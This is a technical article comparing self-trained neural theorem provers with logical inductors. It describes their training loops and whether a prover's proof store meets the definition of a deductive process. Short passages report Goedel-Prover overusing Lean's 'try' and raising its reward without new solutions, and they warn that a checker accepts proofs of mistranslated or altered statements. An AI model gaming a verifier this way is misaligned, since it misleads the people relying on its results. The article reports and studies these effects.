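# Provers Trained on Their Own Verified Proofs Compared with Logical Inductors

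## What are the two kinds of learner, and why compare them?

A neural theorem prover is a machine-learning system that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Many such provers improve by expert iteration. The prover attempts a large set of statements, a program checks every attempted proof, and the proofs that pass become training data for the next round. A logical inductor is a theoretical object from the study of rational belief. It assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises those probabilities day by day, while a separate process lists more and more theorems. Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defined logical inductors in 2016 and proved that they learn many mathematical patterns long before the individual cases have proofs. The evidence for expert iteration is mostly experimental. The two learners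 are worth comparing because both draw on a growing body of proved statements.

### Formal proofs and proof checkers

A formal proof includes every step, even those that the author of an ordinary mathematics paper would expect a competent reader to fill in. According to the official textbook of Lean, a proof system that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, every rule of inference and every step of a calculation must be justified by earlier definitions and theorems, "all the way down to basic axioms and rules". A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules.

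Metamath, an older system, stores proofs in a form a newcomer can read line by line. Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem 2p2e4* (1999) proves in ten steps that two plus two is four.

| Step | Statement | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 = 1 + 1 | definition of 2 |
| 2 | 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) | step 1, put in the second place of the sum |
| 3 | 4 = 3 + 1 | definition of 4 |
| 4 | 3 = 2 + 1 | definition of 3 |
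| 5 | 3 + 1 = (2 + 1) + 1 | step 4, put in the first place of the sum |
| 6 | 2 is a complex number | earlier theorem |
| 7 | 1 is a complex number | axiom |
| 8 | (2 + 1) + 1 = 2 + (1 + 1) | steps 6 and 7, with the theorem that grouping does not affect a sum |
| 9 | 4 = 2 + (1 + 1) | steps 3, 5 and 8 in a chain |
| 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 | steps 2 and 9 |

To check step 8, the program looks up the theorem about grouping, which holds for any three complex numbers, substitutes 2, 1 and 1, and confirms that earlier steps establish all three as complex numbers. It then compares the result with the line as written. None of this requires judgement. The ten steps also depend on earlier theorems, which depend on others. In *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, Anarcocap-socdem (2024), a user of Metamath's mailing list, used the software to count 619 supporting theorems, with 12,178 steps in all. If each theorem's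 proof were written out every time it was used, down to the axioms, the full proof would have about 5.9 trillion steps.

Lean users don't have to deal with most of this detail. They write tactics, short commands that each generate a piece of the underlying proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks the resulting proof. The kernel does nothing else, according to Lean's reference manual. Other people can write their own checkers and compare results. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one that can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, while running only 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original kernel.

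The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and a checker tests only the first. If someone mistranslates a conjecture into Lean, a correct proof of the mistranslation will pass. The guide groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious code. For high-risk cases, it recommends building the proof in a sealed environment, replaying it through the kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirming that the theorem proved matches a trusted copy of the statement. When a system trains on whatever the checker accepts, these precautions protect its training data as well as the people who read the proofs.

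### Why finding a proof is hard

The proof in the Metamath example works by showing that 2 + 2 and 4 both equal 2 + (1 + 1). That expression doesn't appear in the statement, and a checker can't supply it, so somebody had to think of it. A computer could instead list every string of symbols in order of length and check each one, and it would eventually find a proof of any provable statement. But the number of strings grows exponentially with length, so this method is practical only for the tiniest proofs. A long search that fails also doesn't show that no proof exists, because in theories that include ordinary arithmetic, no computable rule gives an upper limit on the length of a provable statement's shortest proof.

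Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, compare formal mathematics to board games. In both, a program can decide automatically whether an attempt succeeded. But a Go player chooses from a finite set of legal moves, whereas a prover faces infinitely many possible next steps, because a step may introduce something from outside the problem, such as a number that witnesses a claim of the form "there exists an x", or a lemma that the rest of the proof depends on. Their starting model had trained on human-written Lean proofs and could search up to 512 positions per attempt, with eight candidate steps at each. With one attempt at each statement, it proved 46.7% of a set of mathlib statements held out of its training data, all of which already had proofs in the library that Lean could check mechanically.

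### Logical uncertainty

Mathematicians often hold opinions about statements they cannot prove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) opens with the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gap between primes, the conjecture remained open, but it seemed natural to believe it a little more. Standard probability theory provides no way to work out how much more.

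The doubt is about logic rather than the world. Garrabrant and colleagues call it logical uncertainty, meaning doubt about a fact that already follows from what one knows. For example, the definition of π already fixes its 87,653rd digit, so someone who doesn't know the digit needs only time at a computer to find it. Doubt about how a hidden coin landed is different, because no amount of thought can settle it without an observation.

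Probability theory does not allow such doubt. Under one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If the digit is a 7, then B follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so A implies B, and B must be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to the denial of B, so B must have probability zero. The law therefore rules out one in ten, the probability most people would give before doing the calculation. A reasoner who obeyed the law from the start would already have to know every logical consequence of the axioms.

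The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Later writers, including the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967, proposed suspending the law until someone has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this removes the contradiction but leaves open what to believe in the meantime.

"Logical Induction" pictures a reasoner that records its beliefs in a vast spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Only the numbers in today's column count as today's beliefs. Most people know immediately that "1 + 1 is even" is true, but for a long sum of ones they have to count. Someone who notices that such a sum is even exactly when the number of ones is even can fill in many cells without calculating each sum. Most of the patterns that matter in mathematics are harder to spot than this one.

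### Expert iteration

Expert iteration comes from game playing. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber split the problem of learning the board game Hex into planning and generalisation. A tree search does the planning by looking ahead through possible moves and replies, slowly and one position at a time. A neural network learns to imitate the search and generalises to positions the search has not examined. The network then guides the next search towards promising moves, which improves the search's play and gives the network better play to imitate. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero uses the same loop. Silver and Hassabis announced it in *AlphaGo Zero* in October 2017, five months after the Hex paper first appeared. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with random weights,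 ran 1,600 simulations before each move, and trained the network to predict both the search's choice of move and the eventual winner. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, still played much better with search, reaching an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for its network without lookahead. A gap of only 200 Elo points means that the stronger player wins three games in four.

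Polu and colleagues applied the method to formal proof, where they define it as "proof search interleaved with learning". The proof checker decides which attempts succeeded, as the rules did in Go. A program that plays Go against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so the difficulty rises as it learns. A prover has no opponent, only a list of statements, and if all of them are too hard it finds no proofs and has nothing new to train on. Polu and colleagues therefore supplied statements of widely varying difficulty, without proofs, so that the easier ones could prepare the model for the harder ones.

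### Logical inductors

A logical inductor treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will both buy and sell that share. Traders are betting strategies that a computer can work out in a reasonable amount of time. A deductive process lists theorems, gradually revealing what the shares are worth. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can increase its winnings without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives an intuitive explanation of why such prices improve over time. Suppose an efficient method identifies a pattern among true sentences, but the prices never come to reflect it. A trader could use the method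 to keep buying underpriced shares, and its winnings would grow without limit. No trader can do that to a logical inductor, so its prices must come to reflect the pattern.

The idea adapts an older argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended those laws by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In de Finetti's version, however, a bookmaker can win by knowing a logical fact that the bettor has not worked out, so only a bettor who knows every logical fact is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against bookmakers with limited computing power, and they give an algorithm that achieves it. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They acknowledge that the algorithm wastes computing resources and has no way to decide which questions deserve thought,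 and that its good properties hold only in the limit or after delays for which the known bounds are poor.

### The database of machine-checked proofs

The comparison is based on a single remark in section 3.2 of the 2016 paper, where Garrabrant and colleagues introduce the deductive process by asking the reader to imagine "a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official curated database". The reasoner watches the database grow and tries to outpace it by giving high probability to conjectures that will later be proved and low probability to those that will later be disproved. Mathlib, which has hundreds of contributors, and Metamath's collection are real databases of this kind. A prover in expert iteration similarly learns from a store of verified proofs that grows with each round. Unlike the imagined reasoner, which reads what others submit, the prover writes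 its own entries.

A logical inductor's most striking property is that it learns general patterns before the individual cases have proofs. If provers trained on their own verified proofs resemble it closely enough, they might do the same, but training might instead only improve them on problems near the ones they trained on. Suppose a prover has proved the first hundred statements in a long family of related statements generated by a simple rule. A prover that has learned the general pattern should do well on the ten-thousandth statement as well as the next, whereas one that has learned only local tricks will handle the next few and then falter. The number of solved problems rises during training in both cases, so a rising count alone cannot distinguish them.

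*Logical Induction* consists of theorems about an idealised market that can run forever, while the work on neural provers mostly counts how many problems a system solves with a fixed amount of computation. Neither literature set out to compare the two kinds of learner. The comparison is an analogy, and it may hold for the supply of proofs but fail for what each system learns from them.

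## How does a prover learn from its own verified proofs?

The main provers that learn from their own proofs all run some version of the same loop:

1. Take a set of formal statements. Nobody needs to have proved them.
2. Use the current model to produce candidate proofs of each statement, either step by step under the control of a search program or as whole proofs.
3. Run every candidate through the proof checker.
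4. Add the accepted proofs to the store of verified proofs, usually after removing duplicates.
5. Train a model on the store, often with human-written proofs mixed in.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new model, and perhaps with new statements.

The policy is the part of a prover that proposes the next step or a whole proof. Many provers also have a critic, which estimates how likely a goal is to be proved or how much work the proof would take. A goal is anything the search still has to prove, whether the original statement or a smaller one left by a proof step. A failed attempt contains no finished proof for the policy to copy, but it can still train the critic, because a goal that a long search has failed to prove is probably a poor place to spend more time. The systems differ in how much they use their failures and in whether each round builds on the previous model or starts again from an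 earlier one.

### GPT-f

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-f, a prover for Metamath that set the pattern for later ones. To prove that 3 + 2 = 5, for example, the model can cite the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C, and supply 4 + 1 as B. That leaves two new goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second follows immediately from the definition of 5, so the search continues with the first.

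The network learned to write such steps from about 3 million examples in Metamath's library, after earlier training on web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. To search for a proof, GPT-f keeps a list of unproved goals. It takes one, samples 32 possible steps, discards the invalid ones, and adds the goals that the valid steps leave to be proved. A search repeats this up to 128 times. At first, only the policy determines the order. Each goal's score is the product of the probabilities of the steps that led to it, and GPT-f takes the goal with the highest score first. Goals reached through many steps tend to score low. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each give a score of about 0.11, while two steps with a probability of 0.4 each give 0.16, so GPT-f takes the goal two steps down first.

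Polu and Sutskever then trained a critic to replace this rule. After each search, they labelled every goal it had visited as proved or unproved, and trained the same network to predict the label. Since a step succeeds only if all its new goals have proofs, GPT-f assigns each of those goals the product of their predicted chances of being proved. If a step leaves two goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.2, both get a value of 0.18, and the search gives the easy one no priority over the hard one.

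The statements came from the training portion of the library, so the model had already been trained on human proofs of them. Polu and Sutskever added the new proofs to the policy's training data, alongside the human ones, and trained the critic on the goals visited in all searches, including failed ones. A goal was labeled "proved" if any search had proved it, even if another had not. They then retrained the whole model on both kinds of data and searched again. They ran two rounds of searching, each taking about 20,000 GPU-hours. Most of the benefit came from the critic. For the larger model, adding new proofs to the policy's data raised success on held-out theorems from 42.6% to 43.2%, and adding the critic as well raised it to 47.2%.

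They also found that overfitting to the training statements badly damaged later rounds. They suspected that an overfitted model made overconfident predictions and explored too little, so they stopped training as soon as its error on separate validation data reached a minimum.

Polu and colleagues adapted the design to Lean in 2022 and changed the critic to predict how long a goal's proof is, rather than whether it has one. The critic uses eleven categories. Category 0 is for goals that the search never proved, category 1 is for proofs of more than 20 steps, and categories 2 to 10 are for progressively shorter proofs. A goal's value is the average category, weighted by the model's probabilities and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The search therefore favours goals with short proofs, which pushes the loop towards shorter proofs over time.

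This version learns less from failure than GPT-f did. Polu and colleagues excluded failed searches, which would have contained only negative examples. From successful searches, they took the unproved goals as negatives. These goals are side branches that the final proof did not need, and the paper acknowledges that some may be provable but were not reached by the search. They pooled the successful searches from all rounds and then removed duplicates, which they found important for stability. In each round, they fine-tuned the same base model for one pass through the data.

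### HyperTree Proof Search

A Go program can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies, but a prover can't neglect any subgoal, because a single unprovable one makes the attempt fail. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) adapts the tree search of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, to handle this. Each pass of the search follows all the subgoals of a chosen tactic at once, so it produces a partial proof with several open subgoals rather than a single path.

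A pass begins at the original statement. The program picks the most promising tactic for that statement, then for each resulting subgoal, and so on until it reaches unexplored goals. The policy proposes tactics for those goals, and Lean or Metamath tests them. A goal counts as solved, with a value of 1, if some tactic finishes it or leaves only solved subgoals. It counts as invalid, with a value of 0, if the checker rejected every tactic the policy proposed or if every valid tactic leads to an invalid subgoal. The critic estimates the value of any other newly explored goal. The program then works back up the tree, multiplying the values of the subgoals to get the value of the goal above them.

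Suppose one tactic splits a statement G into A and B. The tactic for A leaves C and D, and the tactic for B leaves E. One of the policy's proposals solves C, and the critic gives D a value of 0.1 and E a value of 0.6.

| Goal | Source of its value | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | solved | 1 |
| D | critic's estimate | 0.1 |
| E | critic's estimate | 0.6 |
| A | C × D | 0.1 |
| B | E | 0.6 |
| G | A × B | 0.06 |

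The search adds the value of G to a running average for the tactic that split it. If three earlier passes through that tactic had a total value of 0.54, the average was 0.18. The fourth pass brings the total to 0.60 and lowers the average to 0.15. If the search later solves D, the same calculation gives G a value of 0.6. Multiplying the subgoals' values assumes that the subgoals are independent, an assumption Lample and colleagues made for simplicity. When two subgoals depend on the same missing idea, the product is too low, because finding the idea would prove both.

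To choose a tactic t at a goal g in Metamath or Lean, the program looks for the highest value of

Q(g,t) + c · P(t|g) · √N(g) / (1 + N(g,t)).

Q is the running average, P is the policy's probability for the tactic, N(g) and N(g,t) count visits to the goal and to the tactic, and c is a constant that controls exploration. The visits in the denominator include passes still in progress. The policy's probability matters most while a tactic has few visits, and the running average matters more as visits accumulate.

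When a search succeeds, the policy trains only on the smallest proof of the original statement, measured by number of steps in Metamath and by computing time in Lean. Lample and colleagues tested this filter in Equations, a simpler environment they built for proving mathematical identities. The system proved 71.3% of the identities during training when it learned from only the smallest proofs, and 37.5% when it learned from all the proofs each search found.

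The critic also learns from failed searches. Its target is 1 for a solved goal and 0 for an invalid one. An invalid goal may still have a proof, because the 0 means only that the policy failed to propose a tactic that worked. For an unsolved goal with enough visits, the target is the final running average of the tactic that the search favours. Lample and colleagues also tried GPT-f's rule, under which every unsolved goal counts as 0. In Equations, this rule scored 63.1%, compared with 65.6% for no critic and 78.1% for the graded targets, though it did little harm on Metamath.

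HyperTree Proof Search trains its model while it searches for proofs. The machines that search send examples to the machines that train, and fetch the latest model every five minutes. Updating it every hour or every six hours worked less well. The examples wait in a fixed-length queue, where new ones replace the oldest. This online training is much like expert iteration with very short rounds, although Lample and colleagues contrast the two. In the 2022 expert iteration system of Polu and colleagues, the model starts afresh each round, so only the accumulated search data carries over. But in HyperTree Proof Search, old proofs drop out of the queue, so anything the prover retains from them is in its weights.

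### DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover

DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover write a whole proof at once, without a search tree, and Lean then checks it. Both projects focused on supplying statements for the provers to prove.

Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, collected 869,659 mathematics problems from the internet, mainly at the level of high-school and undergraduate competitions, and used the model to translate them into Lean. This translation from informal mathematics into a formal language, called autoformalization, produces many bad statements. Some are too simple, so the model grades each statement and the researchers discard those with the lowest grades. Others have contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. For example, one translation assumed that z² = −1 for every complex number z. The prover tries to derive a contradiction from each statement's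 assumptions alone, and if it succeeds, the researchers discard the statement. The filters left 712,073 statements, but Xin and colleagues estimate that at least a fifth of these were still incorrect.

Attempts to prove a false statement use up their whole computing allowance without finding a proof. Xin and colleagues therefore searched for proofs of each statement and its negation in parallel, and stopped both searches as soon as either succeeded. The accepted proof joined the training data in either case, so a bad translation could still yield a verified proof that the translated statement was false. GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search needed this less, since most of their statements came from libraries of proved theorems.

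Xin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each new batch of proofs, then used it both to translate problems and to prove them. They stopped when another round brought no improvement. The next version, *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024), added reinforcement learning and a tree search. In the search, the model writes a complete proof, Lean checks it, and the program cuts it off at the first error and resumes from there. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) describes this search as a compromise between generating whole proofs and generating single steps.

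Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, ran a simple version of expert iteration. They assembled 1.78 million formal statements, mostly by using two models to translate problems from Numina, a public collection of school and competition problems. The two models write in different styles, and the style of a statement can determine whether the prover succeeds. The prover proved one translation of a problem about an even function in 14 of 16 attempts, but never proved the other.

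In each round, the current prover writes 16 proofs of every statement and Lean checks them. If Lean accepts any, the program adds one accepted proof, chosen at random, to a store of proofs. Training then starts again from the same base model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, on all the proofs in the store, and does not use rejected proofs. The first batch of proofs came from the finished DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, so the loop began with a competent prover.

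In a round over the full set of statements, the prover writes about 28 million proofs. Writing them took 6 hours on 64 GPUs, and checking them took another 10 hours on 8,000 CPUs. One pass of training took about 12 hours on four GPUs. The number of autoformalized statements with a stored proof rose from 72,400 in the first round to 928,200 in the ninth, mostly in jumps when Lin and colleagues added statements. When they enlarged the pool from 270,000 to 882,000 statements, the number with proofs rose from 161,200 to 425,800. The next round, with no new statements, added fewer than 11,000.

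### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof, a reinforcement learning system, in July 2024. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described its design in *Nature* in November 2025. According to a Nature Asia press summary (2025), its training data included 80 million autoformalized statements, about 45 times as many as Goedel-Prover had.

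AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters and guides a tree search. As in HyperTree Proof Search, the tree distinguishes between alternative tactics, of which only one has to work, and subgoals, which all need proofs. A program called the matchmaker chooses which statements to attempt and how much search to allow for each. Half the time, the task is to disprove the statement. The search budget starts at 250 simulations, each a single pass through the tree. Every failure raises the budget by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000, reached after 27 failures in a row. When choosing statements, the matchmaker gives those the system has fully proved a thousandth of the weight of those it classes as interesting, and disproved statements no weight.

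AlphaProof's training continues for a million steps without returning to a base model. The examples come from a buffer of up to 60 million pairs, each of a proof state and a tactic, and a tenth of the training data is human-written steps from mathlib. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof adds another training phase on variants of that problem.

The table compares the six designs in their main training.

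| System | Statements | Search | Kept from a success | Use of a failure | Tries the negation? | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f (Polu and Sutskever) | Metamath training theorems | Best-first, 128 goals | Full proof | Unproved goals train the critic | No | Full retraining each round |
| Lean successor to GPT-f (Polu and colleagues) | mathlib theorems, generated inequalities, collected problems | Best-first, 512 goals | Distinct proof steps and proof lengths | Side branches of successful searches train the critic | No | Same base model each round |
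| HyperTree Proof Search (Lample and colleagues) | Library theorems, competition problems, identities | Tree search over all subgoals together | Steps of the smallest proof | Invalid and unsolved goals train the critic | No | Continuous training |
| DeepSeek-Prover (Xin and colleagues) | 712,073 autoformalized problems | Whole proofs | Proof of the statement or its negation | None | Yes, in parallel | Further fine-tuning each round |
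| Goedel-Prover (Lin and colleagues) | 1.78 million, mostly autoformalized | 16 whole proofs | One accepted proof | None | No | Same base model each round |
| AlphaProof (Hubert and colleagues) | About 80 million autoformalized | Tree search over tactics and subgoals | State–tactic pairs | Larger search budget next time | Yes, half the time | Continuous training |

### Imitating proofs or rewarding them

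Expert iteration trains the policy by imitation. Each update makes the accepted proofs in the store more probable and ignores the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning uses the checker's result as a reward and changes the probability of every attempt, including the failures. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* gives a proof a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. It trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced earlier in 2024 for an informal mathematics model.

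GRPO has the model write a group of proofs for the same statement and compares them with each other. In its standard form, a proof with reward r has the weight

A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. If Lean accepts 4 proofs out of 16, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each accepted proof then has a weight of +1.73 and each rejected proof −0.58, so the update makes the accepted proofs more probable and the rejected ones less. A single success among 16 has a weight of +3.87, because rare successes count for more. The group average does the work of a critic, which saves the cost of training one.

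If Lean rejects all 16 proofs or accepts all 16, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the statement. DeepSeek's researchers therefore chose statements on which the model had a moderate success rate. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes another prover trained by reinforcement learning. Its training leaves out statements that none of the prover's attempts solve, and the paper suggests adding hints, such as partial proofs, to help the prover solve them.

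Lin and colleagues tried training the finished Goedel-Prover further with GRPO, using a reward of +8 for an accepted proof and −8 for a rejected one. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of one accepted and one rejected proof of the same statement. Both methods improved the results when the model had 32 attempts at each problem, but they also led it to overuse `try`, a Lean command that attempts a tactic and carries on whether or not it works. The average proof contained 1.5 uses of `try` before this extra training, 5.2 after GRPO and 10.9 after DPO.

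During GRPO, the average reward kept rising, while the share of statements solved at least once in 16 attempts levelled off after about 20 training steps. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward depends on how often the model succeeds. The model can increase its reward by proving a statement in 12 attempts out of 16 instead of 4, without solving anything new. Goedel-Prover's main training has no such incentive, because it stores one proof per solved statement, whether the prover solves it once or 16 times.

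A single verdict on a whole proof is also a crude signal. If a proof has nine sound steps and then a mistake, ordinary GRPO makes the entire proof less probable. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) therefore adds rewards for individual tactics and penalties of 0.1 for an erroneous tactic and 0.05 for a partially valid one. The verdict on the whole proof still counts. If checking takes more than 15 seconds, the attempt counts as a failure and gets no tactic rewards or penalties.

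Systems often combine imitation and reward. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) uses expert iteration in its first stage, in which the model writes Lean code without reasoning first. It breaks hard problems into subgoals to obtain proofs of them. In the second stage, the model learns to reason at length before writing the proof. It trains first on examples that combine verified proofs with informal reasoning from DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose language model, then by reinforcement learning with the same rewards of 1 and 0.

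### Repairing failed proofs

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where the error is and what remained to prove there. Step-by-step provers can use this kind of information because they get the result of each tactic before choosing the next. Whole-proof provers often did not use it. Baldur, which Emily First and colleagues built in 2023, could repair its proofs, but in early 2025 Goedel-Prover still wrote every proof without feedback. Its developers, Lin and colleagues, listed interaction with Lean as future work.

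Since then, many provers have learned to revise. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* feeds Lean's messages into the model's reasoning and uses reinforcement learning to improve its corrections. Goedel-Prover-V2, also from 2025, added self-correction. After a failure, the model now revises the failed proof, whereas earlier provers would have written another from scratch. The title of *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) describes this change well.

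*Compile to Compress* (2026) combines repair with expert iteration. If the prover's first proof of a training problem fails, it keeps revising its latest attempt until Lean accepts one or the budget runs out. Successful series of revisions become training data for repair, proofs that succeed at the first attempt become training data for writing proofs directly, and the training set balances the two. The prover has to keep generating new examples because its mistakes change as it improves, and some kinds of error appear only after earlier repairs.

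Repair training lets the policy learn from the content of a failed proof by making that proof part of the question and the corrected proof the answer. Goedel-Prover's main training discards rejected proofs, and GRPO only uses them to make similar attempts less likely. A series of repair attempts must still end in an accepted proof, so a statement whose repairs all fail adds nothing to the training data.

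A model can also repair a proof without updating its weights. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (October 2026) includes the instructions for a large language model that works on a Lean proof in rounds. Each round begins with the current proof, a summary of the previous round and Lean's feedback, so the model can build on its earlier work on the problem. The model edits a working file, and the instructions tell it to compare the statement there with the original and restore it if it has changed, so that it doesn't end up proving the wrong theorem.

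Expert iteration is still in use in 2026, though often as one stage among several. *REAL-Prover* (2025), which proposes one tactic at a time, adds newly found proofs to its training data and uses each improved model to retry the statements that the previous one could not solve. *Compile to Compress*, from April 2026, uses the method for repair. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, from June, relies on reinforcement learning but starts from models already trained by imitation. One of them, an early version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, wrote such poor proofs during reinforcement learning that the researchers first had to fine-tune it on another 500,000 examples.

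## Is a prover's store of verified proofs a deductive process?

A logical inductor learns from a deductive process, which Garrabrant and colleagues define as a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each containing the one before. The set for day n usually represents the theorems known by then. A prover's store looks similar, since after each round of expert iteration it contains the finite set of statements for which the prover has found accepted proofs. A store can qualify as a deductive process without meeting a further condition, Γ-completeness, that most of the inductor's known properties require. A truth assignment labels every sentence as true or false. A Γ-complete process eventually rules out exactly the truth assignments that are inconsistent with a theory Γ, such as the axioms of arithmetic. It must therefore be sound, listing only theorems of Γ, and must list enough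 of them for all the others to follow.

### Finite, computable and nested

The store is finite after every round because the prover makes only finitely many attempts. The sequence of stores is computable if some program takes a number n and returns the store after round n. A training run is nearly such a program, but it samples proofs at random, and researchers intervene during the run, as Lin and colleagues did when they added new batches of statements. Lean also checks proofs under a time limit, so a slow machine may reject a proof that a fast one accepts. An idealised run would fix the random seed and the schedule in advance, and would limit computing steps instead of seconds. The sequence must be infinite, but training can stop after nine rounds because the definition allows the store to stay the same from then on.

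Goedel-Prover's stores are nested from round to round, because each round adds to the proofs already there. HyperTree Proof Search and AlphaProof discard old training examples. A log of everything they have proved would still be nested, but they no longer train on all of it.

Researchers sometimes have to remove a result from a real collection of proofs. Lin and colleagues originally counted eight solved problems on PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, then dropped one when they learned that its Lean statement was wrong. A deductive process cannot withdraw a sentence. Once it lists one, the inductor permanently disregards every truth assignment that makes the sentence false.

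### Coverage

The store fails the completeness requirement. Goedel-Prover makes 16 attempts at each statement in a round. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one accepted proof is 1 − (1 − p)^16.

| Solve rate | Chance of a proof in one round | Chance over nine rounds at the same rate | Enumerating all proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | over 99.99% | finds one eventually |
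| 0.1% | 1.6% | 13% | finds one eventually |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | finds one eventually, if any exists |

The last column describes a program that checks every possible proof in order of length. In Garrabrant and colleagues' standard example, the set for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A theorem whose shortest proof has 5,000 characters enters the set on day 5,000, however unlikely a prover would be to find it.

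At a constant solve rate of 0.1%, the prover would also find a proof eventually. But training changes the rate by making proofs like those in the store more probable and other kinds less probable. If the rate started at 0.1% and halved every round, the total chance of finding a proof over infinitely many rounds would be about 3%.

Practical limits can produce a rate of exactly zero, even though a language model usually gives at least a tiny probability to any text. *Prover Agent* (2025), which presents a framework that combines language models with Lean, reports a limit of 16,384 tokens, or word fragments, on the text its prover models handle at once. Only finitely many texts fit in a window of fixed size, so a prover that must fit a statement and its whole proof into one can prove only finitely many theorems, and its store must eventually stop growing. No finite store can be complete for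 arithmetic, because it will leave out some of the sentences "1 = 1", "2 = 2", "3 = 3" and so on, and cannot rule out truth assignments that make the missing ones false.

The store is also limited to statements that someone asked the prover to prove. Of those, Goedel-Prover had solved only about 57% of the autoformalized statements after nine rounds, and 22% of Lean Workbook, a public collection of competition-style problems. The unsolved statements are a mix of hard theorems and false statements, and the store has no information about which are which.

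A smaller gap is that a store of competition problems would not normally contain the axioms of first-order logic. The inductor's definition applies only the logic of "and", "or" and "not" to the listed sentences, and by that logic alone, "every number has property P" does not imply that 4 has property P. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore note that the process must also list these axioms, which include sentences such as "if every number has property P, then 4 has property P". A short program could generate them.

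### A learner that selects its own evidence

A prover's store depends on what the prover manages to prove, whereas an enumerator lists the same theorems in the same order no matter what any learner does. If the prover happens in the first round to prove a statement that it solves in only 0.1% of attempts, training on that proof may enable it to prove similar statements. Otherwise, those statements may never enter the store. Two runs that differ only in their random seeds could therefore end up with different theorems.

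This causes no difficulty for an inductor that only observes the prover, because the idealised prover is still a fixed program with a computable output. The case is harder when the prover uses the inductor's prices to choose what to attempt. The prices and the store then depend on each other, which looks circular. The argument that this is not circular is derived from the 2016 construction and is not a theorem in the paper.

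To set the prices for day n, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues works as follows:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficiently computable traders. Each trader's orders are a function of the prices.
2. It scales down the orders so that no trader can lose more than a set budget under any truth assignment consistent with the theorems listed so far.
3. It adds the traders together into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list and to larger budgets.
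4. It searches for prices at which the large trader's orders for the day gain at most 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

Only step 2 uses the deductive process, and on day n it needs only the sets for days 1 to n. The algorithm's only other inputs are the fixed list of traders and the prices up to day n − 1. The prover and the inductor can therefore take turns. After the prover completes round n, the algorithm sets the prices for day n. The prover can use those prices in round n + 1, and any proofs it finds with their help go into the set for day n + 1.

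Each step is a finite computation that relies only on earlier steps, and together the steps produce one computable, nested sequence of sets. The prices are the same ones the algorithm would have computed if it had received the whole sequence in advance. The theorem that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the prices, that is, make unlimited gains while its possible losses stay bounded, holds for any deductive process, so it holds for this one.

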